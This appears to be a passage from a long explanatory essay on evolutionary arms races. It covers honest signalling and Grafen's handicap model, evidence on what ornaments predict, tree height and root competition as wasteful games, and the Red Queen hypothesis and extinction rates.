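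Let *w*₁ be the rate at which a male's fitness changes with his display, and *w*₂ the rate at which it changes with females' estimate of his quality. Grafen's main condition is that *w*₁/*w*₂ increases with *q*. Because *w*₁ is negative, a better male then loses less by displaying more, relative to what he gains from a higher estimate. Grafen proved that under this condition there is an ESS in which better males display more and *P*(*A*(*q*)) = *q*, so females infer every male's quality exactly. Conversely, he argued that any stable system in which better males display more must meet this condition, and that its displays must be honest and must themselves lower fitness.

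His worked example shows how high the cost can be. He set fitness at *pʳqᵃ*, where *q* is the chance of survival at the minimum display of 1 and *r* measures how strongly females discriminate. If the worst male has quality *q*₀, the stable display is

*A*(*q*) = 1 − *r* ln(ln *q* / ln *q*₀).

With *q*₀ = 0.2, the formula gives these chances of survival:

| Survival at minimum display | Survival at stable display, *r* = 3 | Survival at stable display, *r* = 4 |
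|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 9% | 5% |
| 60% | 10% | 6% |
| 80% | 21% | 14% |

Before they display, the best males are four times as likely to survive as the worst. After they display, the best and worst males have about the same chance of survival when *r* is 3. The best males still have much higher fitness, because those that survive mate far more often. Choosier females get better mates, but they reduce males' survival.

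How much each male displays also depends on the quality of the worst males. Each male has to display enough that slightly worse males would lose by copying him, so adding even worse males at the bottom raises the displays of all the males above them. If *q*₀ were 0.01 instead of 0.2, the best male's survival in the *r* = 3 column would fall from 21 to 11 per cent, even though neither he nor the females had changed.

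In this example a female is no worse off if display has made her mate likely to die. Grafen built another version in which she benefits only from her mate's remaining chance of survival after he displays. Displays in that version were smaller but still honest. Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson later built a fuller game of the same kind. Penn and Számadó report that it had an honest equilibrium only when females did not share the harm that displaying did to males. This left Maynard Smith's worry about the burden on sons partly unanswered, though he had already publicly apologised to Zahavi for his scepticism.

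### The penalty for cheating

Grafen concluded that honesty requires waste. Penn and Számadó argue that his model doesn't support this. In the two-type table, weak males keep short tails because they would lose 0.1 by growing long ones. They never suffer this loss, because they don't cheat. Strong males' survival does fall from 0.8 to 0.6 when they grow long tails, but this doesn't affect what weak males do.

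If a long tail did strong males no harm, their fitness with it would be 1.6, a weak male would still lose by copying them, and the tail would be just as informative. When weak males with long tails survived at a rate of 0.3, the tail harmed all males but carried no information. Harm to honest signallers is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Penn and Számadó trace the harm in Grafen's results to an added assumption, that the worst males' display does them no harm. They think this may be realistic, but honesty doesn't depend on it.

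Magnus Enquist had already described an honest signal that costs nothing to make. In his 1985 model, two animals contesting a resource each give one of two signals before deciding whether to fight. Strong animals give one and weak animals give the other. A weak animal that gave the strong signal would scare off other weak animals, but strong ones would attack it. If those attacks do enough harm, weak animals do better to signal honestly. Grafen counted such a signal as costly because of its consequences, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cost.

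Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) tried to separate the two factors in a laboratory experiment with human participants, reported in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*. They separately varied how much honest signallers lost by signalling and how the gains and losses from signalling differed between high-quality and low-quality signallers. Changing the difference between signallers affected the reliability of communication much more. This supports the theory's account of incentives, but people in a laboratory can reason about a game, so it is not evidence about how any animal's ornament evolved.

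Fromhage and Henshaw explain why many animals might meet the condition for honesty without any special coincidence. If fitness is matings multiplied by survival, a male does poorly by neglecting either. Suppose matings are proportional to the energy he spends on display, and survival to the energy he spends on staying alive. A male with 10 units of energy then does best by spending 5 on each, and a male with 6 units by spending 3 on each. The male with more energy has the larger display, even though neither male is trying to signal his quality. Fromhage and Henshaw found that honesty can fail if spending on survival brings sharply increasing returns, because the best males may then put their extra energy into staying alive.

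### Is an honest display wasteful?

Penn and Számadó conclude that "waste" is the wrong word for a display that brings a male more in matings than he loses in survival. They are right about the individual male. But each competitor in a wasteful race also benefits from escalating, so the display can still be wasteful for the males as a group.

The economist Michael Spence's model of the job market, which Penn and Számadó consider nearly identical to Grafen's, shows the difference. Employers can't observe ability, but education is easier for able applicants, so they get more of it and employers can use it to identify them. This works even if education doesn't make anyone better at the job. In that case, able applicants still benefit from studying, but their studying only helps employers rank applicants.

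The criticism of the handicap principle weakens one defence of burdensome ornaments. If honest signals had to handicap the males that give them, a peacock's train could not carry information without burdening him. Since honest signals can impose little burden, a heavy one needs some other justification. A burdensome ornament may be the smallest display that weak males won't copy, or it may come from Fisher's process and carry no information. It is also uncertain how much ornaments burden males. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, list studies that failed to find what costly signalling predicts, including studies of the peacock's train, the theory's most famous example.

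### What ornaments predict

The broadest evidence on whether ornaments carry information comes from *Synthesis of nature's extravaganza*, by Pollo, Lagisz and colleagues. They combined the data behind 41 meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies, and re-extracted more than half of the results themselves. The final set had 7,428 measured relationships from 375 animal species. For each one, they asked whether animals with more conspicuous traits, such as brighter plumage or longer songs, also did better in some other respect. They expressed the answer as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the trait predicted the other measure perfectly.

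| Measure compared with conspicuousness | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Attractiveness to mates | 0.33 |
| Territory quality | 0.24 |
| Body size | 0.23 |
| Earlier arrival, pairing or breeding | 0.21 |
| Body condition | 0.20 |
| Offspring viability or quality | 0.16 |
| Reproductive success | 0.16 |
| Parasite resistance | 0.12 |
| Survival | 0.11 |
| Parental care | 0.08 |

These results are evidence against purely arbitrary ornaments, which would have no reason to be associated with better condition and should be associated with shorter life. But the ornaments carry only weak information. Based on the squared correlations, they account for about 11 per cent of the variation in attractiveness and 1 per cent of the variation in survival. Pollo and colleagues also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, both for condition and for benefits to the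 animals and their mates, so some of the true average correlations may be lower.

Researchers had measured attractiveness in only a quarter of the species, so some of the traits may not attract mates at all, which could also have lowered the averages. In the limited data that allowed a comparison, Pollo and colleagues found that traits under stronger mate choice were better guides to condition and benefits. Half of the species were birds, so the averages may not hold as well for other animals.

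Ornaments can be harmful even though they correlate positively with survival. A male in good condition may have a longer tail and outlive his rivals, although he would have lived longer without it. For this reason, Grafen had warned against comparing different males to look for the harm a display does. The direct test is to change the ornament and see what happens to similar males.

### Attractive sons or fitter offspring

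An ornament may reveal that a male has a good territory or few parasites, and a female can benefit from that whatever genes he carries. In species whose males provide only sperm, she can benefit from a male's quality mainly through her offspring. Fisher's explanation requires only that attractive males have attractive sons, while the "good genes" explanation requires that they have genes that make their offspring fitter in general, including their daughters.

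Prokop and colleagues (2012) compared these predictions using more than two decades of studies and put the result in their title, *Meta-analysis suggests choosy females get sexy sons more than "good genes"*. In 2021, *Selection in males purges the mutation load on female fitness* still described the evidence for good genes as scant. The link that Pollo and colleagues found between conspicuousness and offspring viability doesn't contradict this, because a chick's survival also depends on its parents' care and territory, and a female may invest more in the young of an attractive male.

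Some biologists doubt both genetic benefits. *Explaining sex* (2025) cites a review of 95 studies of 50 bird species that found little or no evidence that female choice brings any genetic benefit. It argues that females choose the males they can raise the most young with. In species where males help raise the young, the correlations with territory and care fit that view, although the correlation with care is the smallest in the table.

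A fruit-fly experiment shows why the genetic explanations are hard to separate. *An experimental test for indirect benefits in Drosophila melanogaster* (2007) compared the descendants of males that had succeeded in mating with those of males that had failed. The descendants of successful males did better, but almost entirely because the males among them got more matings. This fits Fisher's explanation, but it could also fit good genes if the sons inherited better general condition and put all of the surplus into courtship.

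Both explanations can be true of the same tail. If its length depends partly on a male's condition and partly on genes for long tails, a choosy female's sons may inherit both good health and long tails. Her preference then spreads because her sons are healthier and because other females prefer them. Eshel, Volovik and Sansone (2000), in *On Fisher–Zahavi's handicapped sexy son*, modelled the two benefits together in a population where a female's choice of mate affected her offspring's genes but not their number.

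### When the information costs too much

Even if a tail were purely a signal of quality, the benefit of the information might not outweigh the harm from the extra deaths. Suppose the two-type example starts with 100 strong and 100 weak males. If all have short tails, 80 strong and 50 weak males survive, and females choosing at random mate with a strong one 62 per cent of the time. If the strong males grow long tails, only 60 of them survive, but each mates twice as often as a weak male, so 71 per cent of matings are with strong males. If a female raises five young with a strong mate and four with a weak one, the average number of young per female rises by 2 per cent, but the population has 15 per cent fewer breeding males. That loss may not matter where males provide only sperm, but it could matter a great deal where they feed the young.

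Long tails may also make males worse fathers. The male paradise flycatcher helps raise his young while carrying a tail up to two and a half times as long as his body. Price, Schluter and Heckman (1993), in *Sexual selection when the female directly benefits*, modelled a species in which males in good condition help females raise more young and also have longer tails. In the model, the tail itself makes a male less helpful. They assumed that condition is not inherited, so the average male's condition never improves.

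In that model, a female with a stronger preference than her neighbours gets a mate in better condition, so her preference spreads. Tails then lengthen in males of every condition, and each added centimetre does a little more harm to the young. The preference stops growing only when the harm from a slightly longer tail cancels the benefit of a slightly healthier mate. The average number of young per female can fall steadily until then, even though every female that chooses by tail length has accurate information.

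The result is different if the tail does no harm to the young, for example when males give no care but healthier males pass on fewer parasites. Females then do better on average as their preference grows, and that preference can keep growing almost without limit. Price and colleagues therefore expect the most extreme ornaments in species where the ornament harms only the males.

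## Trees that grow tall to escape each other's shade

Waste is easier to identify in a tree trunk than in a peacock's train, partly because it is hard to measure what peahens learn from the train. A trunk mainly holds leaves up to the light, and a forest receives the same light whether its trees are 2 metres tall or 40. Falster and Westoby (2003), in *Plant height and evolutionary games*, therefore call the vertical structure of the world's vegetation inefficient for plant growth and explain it as the outcome of arms races.

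### What a trunk costs

A tree builds its trunk from sugars it could have put into leaves, roots or seeds. The trunk also has to thicken as it grows taller, or it will buckle. *A tree's quest for light* (Fransson, Brännström and Franklin, 2020) uses a formula in which the smallest safe diameter rises with height to the power 3/2. A tree twice as tall therefore needs a trunk 2.8 times as thick, which takes 16 times as much wood if the trunk keeps the same shape.

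Sapwood, the outer wood that carries water to the leaves, needs upkeep. In the model of Fransson and colleagues, maintaining and replacing sapwood takes 3 per cent of its mass each year, compared with 50 per cent for leaves. But a longer trunk contains more sapwood for the same leaves, and with the model's values, the upkeep of the trunk's sapwood equals that of the leaves once the trunk is about 33 metres long. Leaves at the top of a tall tree may also run short of water, because they have to draw it further against gravity and friction. A tall tree also catches more wind, which bends it harder at the base.

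The light a tree gains from its height depends on how tall its neighbours are. A tree 5 metres tall stands in full sun among trees of 4 metres and in deep shade among trees of 20. In *On strategies of plant behaviour*, Morris, Lundberg and Brown (2016) give a simple model in which a tree's best height is *u* + θ, where *u* is its neighbours' height and θ is the small extra height that lifts it out of their shade. Every tree does best when it is slightly taller than the rest, so if height had no drawbacks they would grow forever.

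Plants respond to neighbours by growing upwards, even before being shaded. *Mixing varieties mitigates early root competition in wheat* (2025) describes how they detect neighbours from a change in the ratio of red to far-red light coming off their leaves.

### Two trees sharing the light

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two trees share 100 units of light energy. If they are equally tall, each gets 50. For every metre by which one exceeds the other, the taller tree gets 5 units more and the shorter one 5 units less. A trunk of height *h* metres costs its owner *h*²/4 units. A tree of height *h* beside one of height *k* is then left with

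50 + 5(*h* − *k*) − *h*²/4.

The table gives this net income for the first tree.

| | Other tree at ground level | Other tree 5 m | Other tree 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First tree at ground level** | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **First tree 5 m** | 68.75 | 43.75 | 18.75 |
| **First tree 10 m** | 75 | 50 | 25 |

Each extra metre of height brings a tree 5 units of light, but takes more units to grow than the metre before. The first metre takes 0.25 units, the tenth 4.75 and the eleventh 5.25, so a tree does best to stop at 10 metres, whatever the other tree does. Once both have grown to 10 metres, each gets the same 50 units of light it would have had if both had stayed at ground level, but has used 25 of them to grow its trunk. Neither tree can escape this alone, because one that stopped at 9 metres would save 4.75 units of wood and lose 5 units of light.

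If growing a trunk to height *h* takes twice as many units, *h*²/2, the sixth metre uses 5.5 units, more than it brings in, so both trees stop at 5 metres. Each uses 12.5 units on its trunk and keeps 37.5. Both are better off than before, although the same change could never help a tree that stood alone. If growing the trunk instead takes only *h*²/8 units, both trees grow to 20 metres, use all 50 units on their trunks and have nothing left for seed.

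If each extra metre of height brings a tree *s* units of light, and growing a trunk *h* metres tall uses the energy from *ch*² units, the trees stop at a height of *s*/(2*c*) and each loses *s*²/(4*c*) units. Doubling the energy needed to grow a trunk of a given height halves the loss, but doubling the light gained per metre quadruples it.

### From two trees to a forest

*Tree height and crown shape, as results of competitive games* (Iwasa, Cohen and Leon, 1985) analyses a whole community of trees, in which leaves shade only the leaves below them. When all the trees have the same height at equilibrium, that height is lower where growing tall takes more of a tree's resources, as in the two-tree game. It is greater where trees stand closer together or carry more leaves, because there is more shade to escape.

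Thick crowns make the trees shorter. A tree that grows one metre taller than its neighbours lifts only a small part of a thick crown above them, but may lift nearly all of a thin one. When crowns are thin enough, trees of different heights can coexist with equal fitness, because the shorter trees get less light but grow less wood.

Iwasa and colleagues also let the placement of leaves along the trunk vary. Their model predicts that a lone tree will have a hemispherical crown. As the stand gets denser, the predicted crown moves up, though the model still predicts some leaves all the way down to the ground.

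How completely the plants share the light determines whether they have anything left for reproduction. The University of Texas at Austin's *Competitive games among plants* gives an example by the ecologist Caroline Farrior, which starts with a community of short plants. A taller plant arrives, takes light from the others and replaces them, and then a still taller one replaces it. Each newcomer does well only while its neighbours are shorter. The last community is so tall that its members put everything into height and produce no offspring.

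In Farrior's second version, each plant's territory is partly its own, so some of the shade it casts falls on its own leaves. Being taller than the neighbours then brings only half the benefit. The race stops at a lower height, where the plants can still reproduce, though at only a fraction of the best possible rate. Similarly, in the two-tree game, if each extra metre brings 2.5 units instead of 5, both trees stop at 5 metres and keep 43.75 units.

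In the original two-tree game, two equally tall trees would use all the energy they get from light on their trunks if they grew to about 14.1 metres. They stop at 71 per cent of that height, about 10 metres, where their trunks use half of that energy.

Competition affects a tree's shape as well as its height. In the simulations in *Latitudinal effects on crown shape evolution*, competition for light forced trees to build large trunks, so the crowns that evolved were always far from the most productive shape. Wider, less top-heavy crowns evolved on poorer sites, where trees stood further apart.

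### Roots as well as trunks

Trees also compete underground. *Evolutionarily Stable Strategy Carbon Allocation to Foliage, Wood, and Fine Roots* (Dybzinski, Farrior and colleagues, 2011) models trees that need both light and nitrogen. The soil releases nitrogen at a fixed rate, and each tree's uptake depends on how much fine root it has compared with its neighbours. Nitrogen limits how many leaves a tree can build. The tree puts any carbon it doesn't use for leaves, roots or seeds into wood, and a tree that adds wood faster reaches the canopy sooner.

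Suppose every tree has *L* layers of leaves and *R* grams of fine root for each square metre of crown. A tree that grows 1 per cent more root than the others gets 1 per cent more nitrogen, and can build 1 per cent more leaves. Let *b* be the yearly surplus from one more layer at the bottom of the crown, and *c* the yearly cost of a gram of root. The extra roots bring in 0.01*Lb* and cost 0.01*Rc*. No tree gains by changing its roots when these are equal, so the stable amount is

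*R* = *Lb*/*c*.

With Dybzinski and colleagues' values for temperate broadleaved trees, this comes to about 445 grams of carbon under three layers of leaves, 235 under four and 23 under five. Trees on richer soils have more leaves, but the lowest leaves grow in deeper shade and gain less carbon, so trees benefit less from competing for the nitrogen to build them.

If all the trees halved their roots, each would still get the same nitrogen, because the total supply is fixed and their shares would not change. They would have more carbon left, and their trunks would grow faster. In this model the waste is therefore in the roots, since the number of leaves at the ESS also gives the fastest growth. Dybzinski and colleagues measure how well a stand is doing by the growth of its trunks, so their result doesn't show how much of the trunk is itself waste.

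Dybzinski and colleagues compared the model with measurements from 152 forest stands. Stands that put a larger share of their growth into fine roots put a smaller share into wood, while the share going to leaves hardly varied with either. The model had predicted this without being fitted to the data. Its predictions of absolute amounts were worse. In the model, the most productive forests grow the least fine root, but in the data they grow more of it. The model also implies that roots disappear where nitrogen is plentiful, which they call obviously wrong.

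A good match between a model and forest data is weak evidence for a race. Dybzinski (2017), in *Forest productivity and carbon storage under climate change*, built a forest model that could run with or without competition between strategies. Without competition, trees used their resources in the most productive way. Both versions predicted the same general trends, such as more leaf growth in a longer growing season, but the amounts differed, by a factor of two to five for leaf growth. A researcher who adjusts a model without competition to fit existing forests could therefore get the trends right and still be wrong about why trees have trunks. Experiments that change a plant's neighbours test for a race more directly.

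### Plants that match their neighbours

Botany One's *Height growth regulation in a crowded stand* describes an experiment in which Nagashima and Hikosaka grew potted *Chenopodium album*, a common weed, in a crowded outdoor stand and raised or lowered some of the pots. The raised plants slowed their upward growth until they were about as tall as their neighbours, although staying ahead could have brought them more light.

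The two-tree game instead predicts that a tree on a mound would grow the same 10-metre trunk and keep its lead, because an extra metre is worth 5 units however far ahead the tree already is. The weeds behaved more like the trees under the rule *u* + θ, for which height is worth little once they are out of the shade. Lifting or lowering a plant also affected the thickness of its stem, which suggests that plants trade height against stability. A plant that stands above its neighbours loses their shelter from the wind.

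Some plants also adjust their growth to whether they can outgrow their neighbours. *Decision-making in plants under competition* (2017) reports an experiment with *Potentilla reptans*, a creeping herb, in which filters imitated neighbours of different heights and densities. The plants grew most steeply upwards among short, dense neighbours, which cast heavy shade but were low enough to outgrow. They grew less steeply among tall neighbours, where a small plant would have used a lot of resources to gain height and still been in the shade.

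These plants avoid the most pointless growth, such as growing further above a canopy they have already cleared. They still don't show restraint in the sense of the payoff table, because each one matches its tall neighbours, and a stand of plants that all match each other can settle at a height that is bad for all of them. Both species are also small herbs, which can adjust their height within weeks, whereas a tree commits to a trunk for decades.

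### Soybeans in shared soil

Nobody can grow a forest where the trees all stay short instead of competing for light, but experimenters can stop roots from competing by giving each plant its own soil. In *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition* (2001), Gersani, Brown and colleagues grew some soybeans alone and others in pairs. Each pair shared twice the soil and nutrients of a lone plant, so the supply per plant was the same.

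| | Plants with their own soil | Plants sharing soil |
|---|---|---|
| Seed pods per plant | 8.70 | 7.66 |
| Seeds per pod | 1.87 | 1.72 |
| Weight of a seed (g) | 0.205 | 0.195 |

Plants that shared soil grew 85 per cent more root than plants with their own soil, which produced 30 per cent more seed by weight. The two groups had the same total weight, so the sharers had moved growth from seeds to roots, as the theory predicted. A plant benefits as much from nutrients taken from a neighbour as from nutrients that would otherwise have gone unused, so a plant that shares soil keeps adding roots after extra roots have stopped increasing the total harvest.

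Critics pointed out that a plant in a shared container could also send its roots through twice as much soil, and plants are known to grow more root when they have more room. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *No neighbour-induced increase in root growth of soybean and sunflower*, tried to remove this difference. They grew two plants in each pot, with 4.5 litres of soil each, and separated them with either a plastic film or a fine nylon mesh that let water and dissolved nutrients through but not roots. Soybeans grew the same amount of root and seed with either divider. Sunflowers beside a mesh were smaller than those beside a film, and if anything had less root.

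Cabal (2022), in *Root tragedy of the commons*, replied that the mesh had removed the competition too. Nutrients move through a mesh only if one side has less than the other, and two identical plants use up their soil at the same rate, so neither takes anything from its neighbour. Such an experiment can show whether plants react to chemicals from another plant's roots, but the original theory doesn't require them to. It requires only that a plant keep adding roots as long as they take in more than they use. Chen and colleagues had themselves suggested that slow movement through the soil might have left the nutrients only partly shared.

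Cabal also defended the extra soil in the original experiment, arguing that sharing means having access to a neighbour's soil and that the soil per plant was the same in both groups. In his reconstruction of the model by Gersani and colleagues, a plant that shares with one other grows 15 per cent more root than a plant alone, and a plant that shares with nine others grows 30 per cent more, with the same amount of soil per plant in each case.

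Cabal's argument about the mesh is convincing, so the later soybean experiment doesn't refute the earlier one. It is less clear why the sharers in the earlier experiment grew so much root. They may have responded partly to the size of the pot, which would then explain some of the lost seed. The effect also isn't universal. Chen and colleagues list oats, wild pansy, big bluestem and field mustard as species whose roots simply followed the nutrient supply, while experiments on peas and common beans have produced conflicting results.

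### Fewer and larger plants

Morris and colleagues describe competition for nutrients and for light with the same equation. A plant's share of the resource depends on its investment raised to a power α. For nutrients, α is about 1, because a gram of root has about the same access to them whichever plant it belongs to. For light, α is greater than 1, because the taller plant takes more than its proportional share.

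In the extreme case, *N* plants compete for a supply that they would use up anyway, and they invest only in taking it from each other. At equilibrium they spend a fraction α(*N* − 1)/*N* of the supply on the contest. When α is 1, this equals the fraction that rivals lose in the graded contest of the first section. When α is 2, even two plants spend everything they get.

Plants that use all their resources to compete can't replace themselves, so the population shrinks until the survivors can. Suppose an area could support 100 plants if none of them competed. With α at 1, it supports 10, which use 90 per cent of the supply to compete. With α at 2, it supports about two, which use 98 per cent. The harm is therefore a smaller population, one of the two possible outcomes of crowding. The effect is weaker in real plants, since their roots and stems also bring in resources that no other plant would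 have used. But its direction is consistent with forests, which have a few large plants made mostly of wood.

### Is the height wasted?

Height has uses other than escaping shade. A seed that falls from a tall tree has longer to drift on the wind. High leaves are out of reach of many grazing animals and ground fires, and the protection from grazing is useful even if every tree has it. *No evidence of a generalized potential cost of apical dominance* mentions the hypothesis that tall plants attract more pollinators or exchange more pollen by wind than their shorter neighbours. That advantage is partly relative, so it might disappear if all the plants grew taller together.

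Such benefits justify some height, but not necessarily much. Suppose that each metre in the original two-tree game also brings 1 unit of benefit that takes nothing from the other tree, such as better seed dispersal. The best height for the pair is then 2 metres, at which each tree nets 51 units. But each metre is now worth 6 units to the tree that grows it, so both grow to 12 metres and net 26 units, about half of what they could have had.

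Trees in a dense forest typically grow taller and narrower than trees of the same species in the open. If tall trunks were mainly for dispersal or safety, crowding should make little difference to height. A lone tree is still an imperfect guide to how trees would grow without a race because, as Cabal notes, evolution can fix an excessive investment so firmly that a plant makes it even with no competitor nearby. Part of the trunk of an oak in an empty field may be left over from its ancestors' competition. Crops offer a better comparison, since, according to *Biomass Allocation Responses to Root Interactions in Wheat Cultivars*, shorter varieties brought some of the large rises in yield during the green revolution.

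Tree trunks can be very useful to species outside the competition for light. Woodpeckers nest in them, beetles eat the dead wood, and climbing plants use them to reach the light without growing trunks of their own. Trunks also store carbon. *Competition alters predicted forest carbon cycle responses to nitrogen availability* (Weng, Dybzinski and colleagues, 2019) compared simulated forests in which competition determined how trees divided their growth between wood and other parts with forests in which that division was fixed. As nitrogen increased, the competing trees put a larger share of their growth into wood, and forest mass rose more steeply than with a fixed division. On fertile soils, part of the carbon that forests keep out of the air is therefore a by-product of competition between trees.

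The race also deprives small plants on the forest floor of light, whether or not they take part. Tall trunks are wasteful for the trees themselves, which could put more resources into seed if all of them were shorter, but this doesn't mean the world would be better with shorter forests.

### Why trees stop growing

The race in height ends because each tree supplies all the energy for its own trunk, and each extra metre takes more energy than the last. Hardin's herders, by contrast, share the damage from each extra animal's grazing. Suppose that, in the two-tree game, a fifth of the energy for each trunk came from the other tree. That fifth would no longer limit a tree's own growth, so both would reach 12.5 metres and keep 11 units instead of 25. If the other tree supplied a third, both would grow to 15 metres, and their trunks would take more energy than all the light they received could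 provide.

Real trees do bear a small part of the burden of each other's height, since a tree that blows over can bring down its neighbours. But each tree has to grow and maintain its own wood, and it bears most of the risk of growing tall. A tree that uses more energy than it captures dies or leaves no seed, whatever happens to the trees around it.

The gain from height is also limited, because a tree can't get more than full sun. Once it has cleared the canopy, another metre brings little more light and takes more resources than any metre before it. In Lande's model of runaway selection, by contrast, the reward for a longer tail can keep growing.

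These limits prevent trees from ruining themselves, but trees may have put most of their energy into wood by the time they stop growing taller. Light wood, which takes less energy to build, makes this worse. In the model of Fransson and colleagues, which treats the surrounding canopy as given, trees with light wood grow taller than trees with dense wood. The best strategy in the model is to widen the crown a little, grow up towards the canopy, widen the crown again in the sun, and then stop growing and put everything into seed. A tree that responds only to the light at its present height may never reach the canopy, because the first few metres of trunk bring too little extra light to make up for the energy used to build them.

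## Species that must keep adapting to hold their place

A tree stops growing taller when another metre of trunk takes more energy than the extra light brings in. A contest between a parasite and its host, or a predator and its prey, may never settle like this, because each side's new adaptations make the other's old ones less useful. Biologists name this idea after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is. The name now covers several claims, some about millions of years of fossils and others about a few generations of worms, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

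### Van Valen's law

Leigh Van Valen, a biologist at the University of Chicago, introduced the name "Red Queen's Hypothesis" in 1973. He used data on the lifespans of 25,000 taxonomic groups, such as genera and families, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen’s Hypothesis* (2017) recounts that he had wanted to show that a group becomes more likely to die out as it ages, but he found that it becomes neither more nor less likely to do so.

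Van Valen plotted the share of groups that lasted at least *t* million years. If the risk of extinction is the same at every age, this share is

*S*(*t*) = exp(−λ*t*),

where λ is the risk per million years. On a logarithmic scale the curve is then a straight line with slope −λ. It would flatten if older groups were safer and steepen if they were more vulnerable. With λ at 0.1, for example, 37 per cent of genera last 10 million years, and 37 per cent of those last 10 million more. Van Valen, in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, later summarised the finding as a constant risk within almost every group whose members live in similar ways, though the risk differs from one such group to another.

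A straight line is unsurprising for radioactive atoms, which decay at a constant rate and don't adapt. But if selection keeps fitting a species better to its surroundings, its risk of extinction should fall. Van Valen's explanation was that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are also adapting. He assumed that they all divide a fixed quantity of resources, so whatever one species gains, others lose. "No species can ever win", he wrote, because the others then adapt or give way to new competitors, and the first species loses its advantage.

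This argument implies a constant risk of extinction, but so do other explanations. If most species died out in disasters that no adaptation could have prepared them for, a species' age wouldn't affect its risk either. The straight lines therefore can't show that competition between species was the cause.

### Are older groups safer after all?

The law still describes mammals well. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, tested it on fossil species in 19 orders, such as rodents and primates. A constant risk of extinction best described 16 of the orders, and in the other three, older species were more at risk.

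The idea that a group's extinction risk doesn't depend on its age fits the marine evidence less well. Finnegan, Payne and Wang (2008), in *The Red Queen Revisited*, found that older marine genera were generally less likely to die out, even within most orders, though they couldn't rule out that uneven sampling or the way taxonomists define genera had produced the pattern. Nautilus' *What does evolutionary age have to do with a species extinction* reports a similar result for sharks and rays, in which species about 4 million years old were more vulnerable than those that had lasted 20 million. For fossil insects, *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* reports that age made no difference in stable periods, but older lineages were more at risk during the mass extinction at the end of the Permian.

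Older genera can have a lower average risk of extinction even if no genus becomes tougher with age. In a made-up example, 100 fragile genera each have a 50 per cent chance of dying out in every period, and 100 robust ones each have a 10 per cent chance. In the first period, 30 per cent of all the genera die out. By the fourth, most of the fragile ones have died out, and the overall risk is 16 per cent.

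Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, tested whether this effect is enough to explain the marine record. They gave each simulated genus a fixed toughness and a new draw of luck at every extinction event, then removed as many genera as died out in the fossil record. By adjusting only the importance of luck, they accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in how survival depended on age across 84 events. Letting genera become tougher or weaker over time didn't improve the fit. In the best-fitting version, more than half of the genera that died out were tough enough to have survived with average luck.

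James Saulsbury and colleagues have another explanation. In their model, all species are equally good competitors for a limited resource, and their populations rise and fall by chance. New species start with small populations, so chance often eliminates them early. The model closely fitted the lifespans of fossil zooplankton. In the University of Kansas's *Scientists may have cracked the ‘aging process’ in species*, Saulsbury says the model doesn't really refute Van Valen, because in both theories species die out through competition for limited resources. But Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, produced similar curves from a model in which species don't compete. Johnson also doubts that young species generally face a higher risk.

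So the law isn't universal, but the cases where it holds or fails are weak evidence for or against Van Valen's explanation. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) challenge the explanation more directly, arguing that the Red Queen hypothesis holds only in a few unusual circumstances. They deny that species adapt continuously, that other organisms are important causes of extinction, and that life divides up a fixed quantity of resources. If the total can grow, one species can gain without another losing.

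### Four claims under one name

Geneticists later took over the name for much faster processes. The claims below can be true or false independently of each other.

| Name | Claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Law of constant extinction | Among groups with similar ways of life, the risk of extinction doesn't depend on age | Lifespans of fossil groups |
| Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis | The risk stays constant because species keep worsening each other's environment | Causes of extinctions |
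| Red Queen dynamics | Rivals or enemies keep adapting, but their relative standing stays about the same | Enemies from different times, tested against each other |
| Red Queen hypothesis for sex | Sexual reproduction persists because parasites keep evolving | Sexual and asexual hosts exposed to evolving parasites |

Sex need not benefit hosts, for example, even if they and their parasites adapt to each other forever. It did in an early model, but according to *Selection for Plastic, Pathogen-Inducible Recombination in a Red Queen Model*, later simulations showed that the benefit is less general than biologists had expected.

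### Running for life or for dinner

*Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) describes an arms race as a sequence in which an adaptation on one side changes the selection on the other, which evolves a counter-adaptation, and so on. It distinguishes races within a species from races between species, and symmetric races from asymmetric ones. Trees of one species growing towards the light are in a symmetric race, because they are all getting better at the same thing. Cuckoos and the birds that raise their young are in an asymmetric race, because cuckoos evolve eggs that are harder to recognise while their hosts evolve to recognise them better.

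If foxes and rabbits both become faster at the same pace, the foxes catch as many rabbits as before and both species put more energy into muscle. Both would be better off if both were slower, so the race is wasteful. But unlike two trees of the same species, foxes and rabbits have unequal stakes. A rabbit that loses a chase will never breed again, while a fox that loses one only misses a meal. Being slightly slower therefore reduces a rabbit's fitness more than a fox's, so selection for speed acts more strongly on rabbits. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life-dinner principle. It suggests that prey will tend to stay ahead of their predators.

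The advantage can instead go to the enemy if most of the prey or hosts never meet it. Suppose that cuckoos lay in one nest in 50, and that a young cuckoo kills all of its host's own chicks. A host that accepts every cuckoo egg loses only 2 per cent of its young on average, while a cuckoo whose eggs are always recognisable leaves no young. Selection is therefore much stronger on the cuckoo than on the host. Biologists call this the rare-enemy principle. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, by McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, describes a tug of war between this principle and the life-dinner principle.

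Stronger selection is one of several reasons one side may evolve faster. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) modelled contests in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. When mutations were rare, a population did better in the long run if it had shorter generations, more frequent mutations, more members or stronger selection than its enemy.

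### Escalation and cycling

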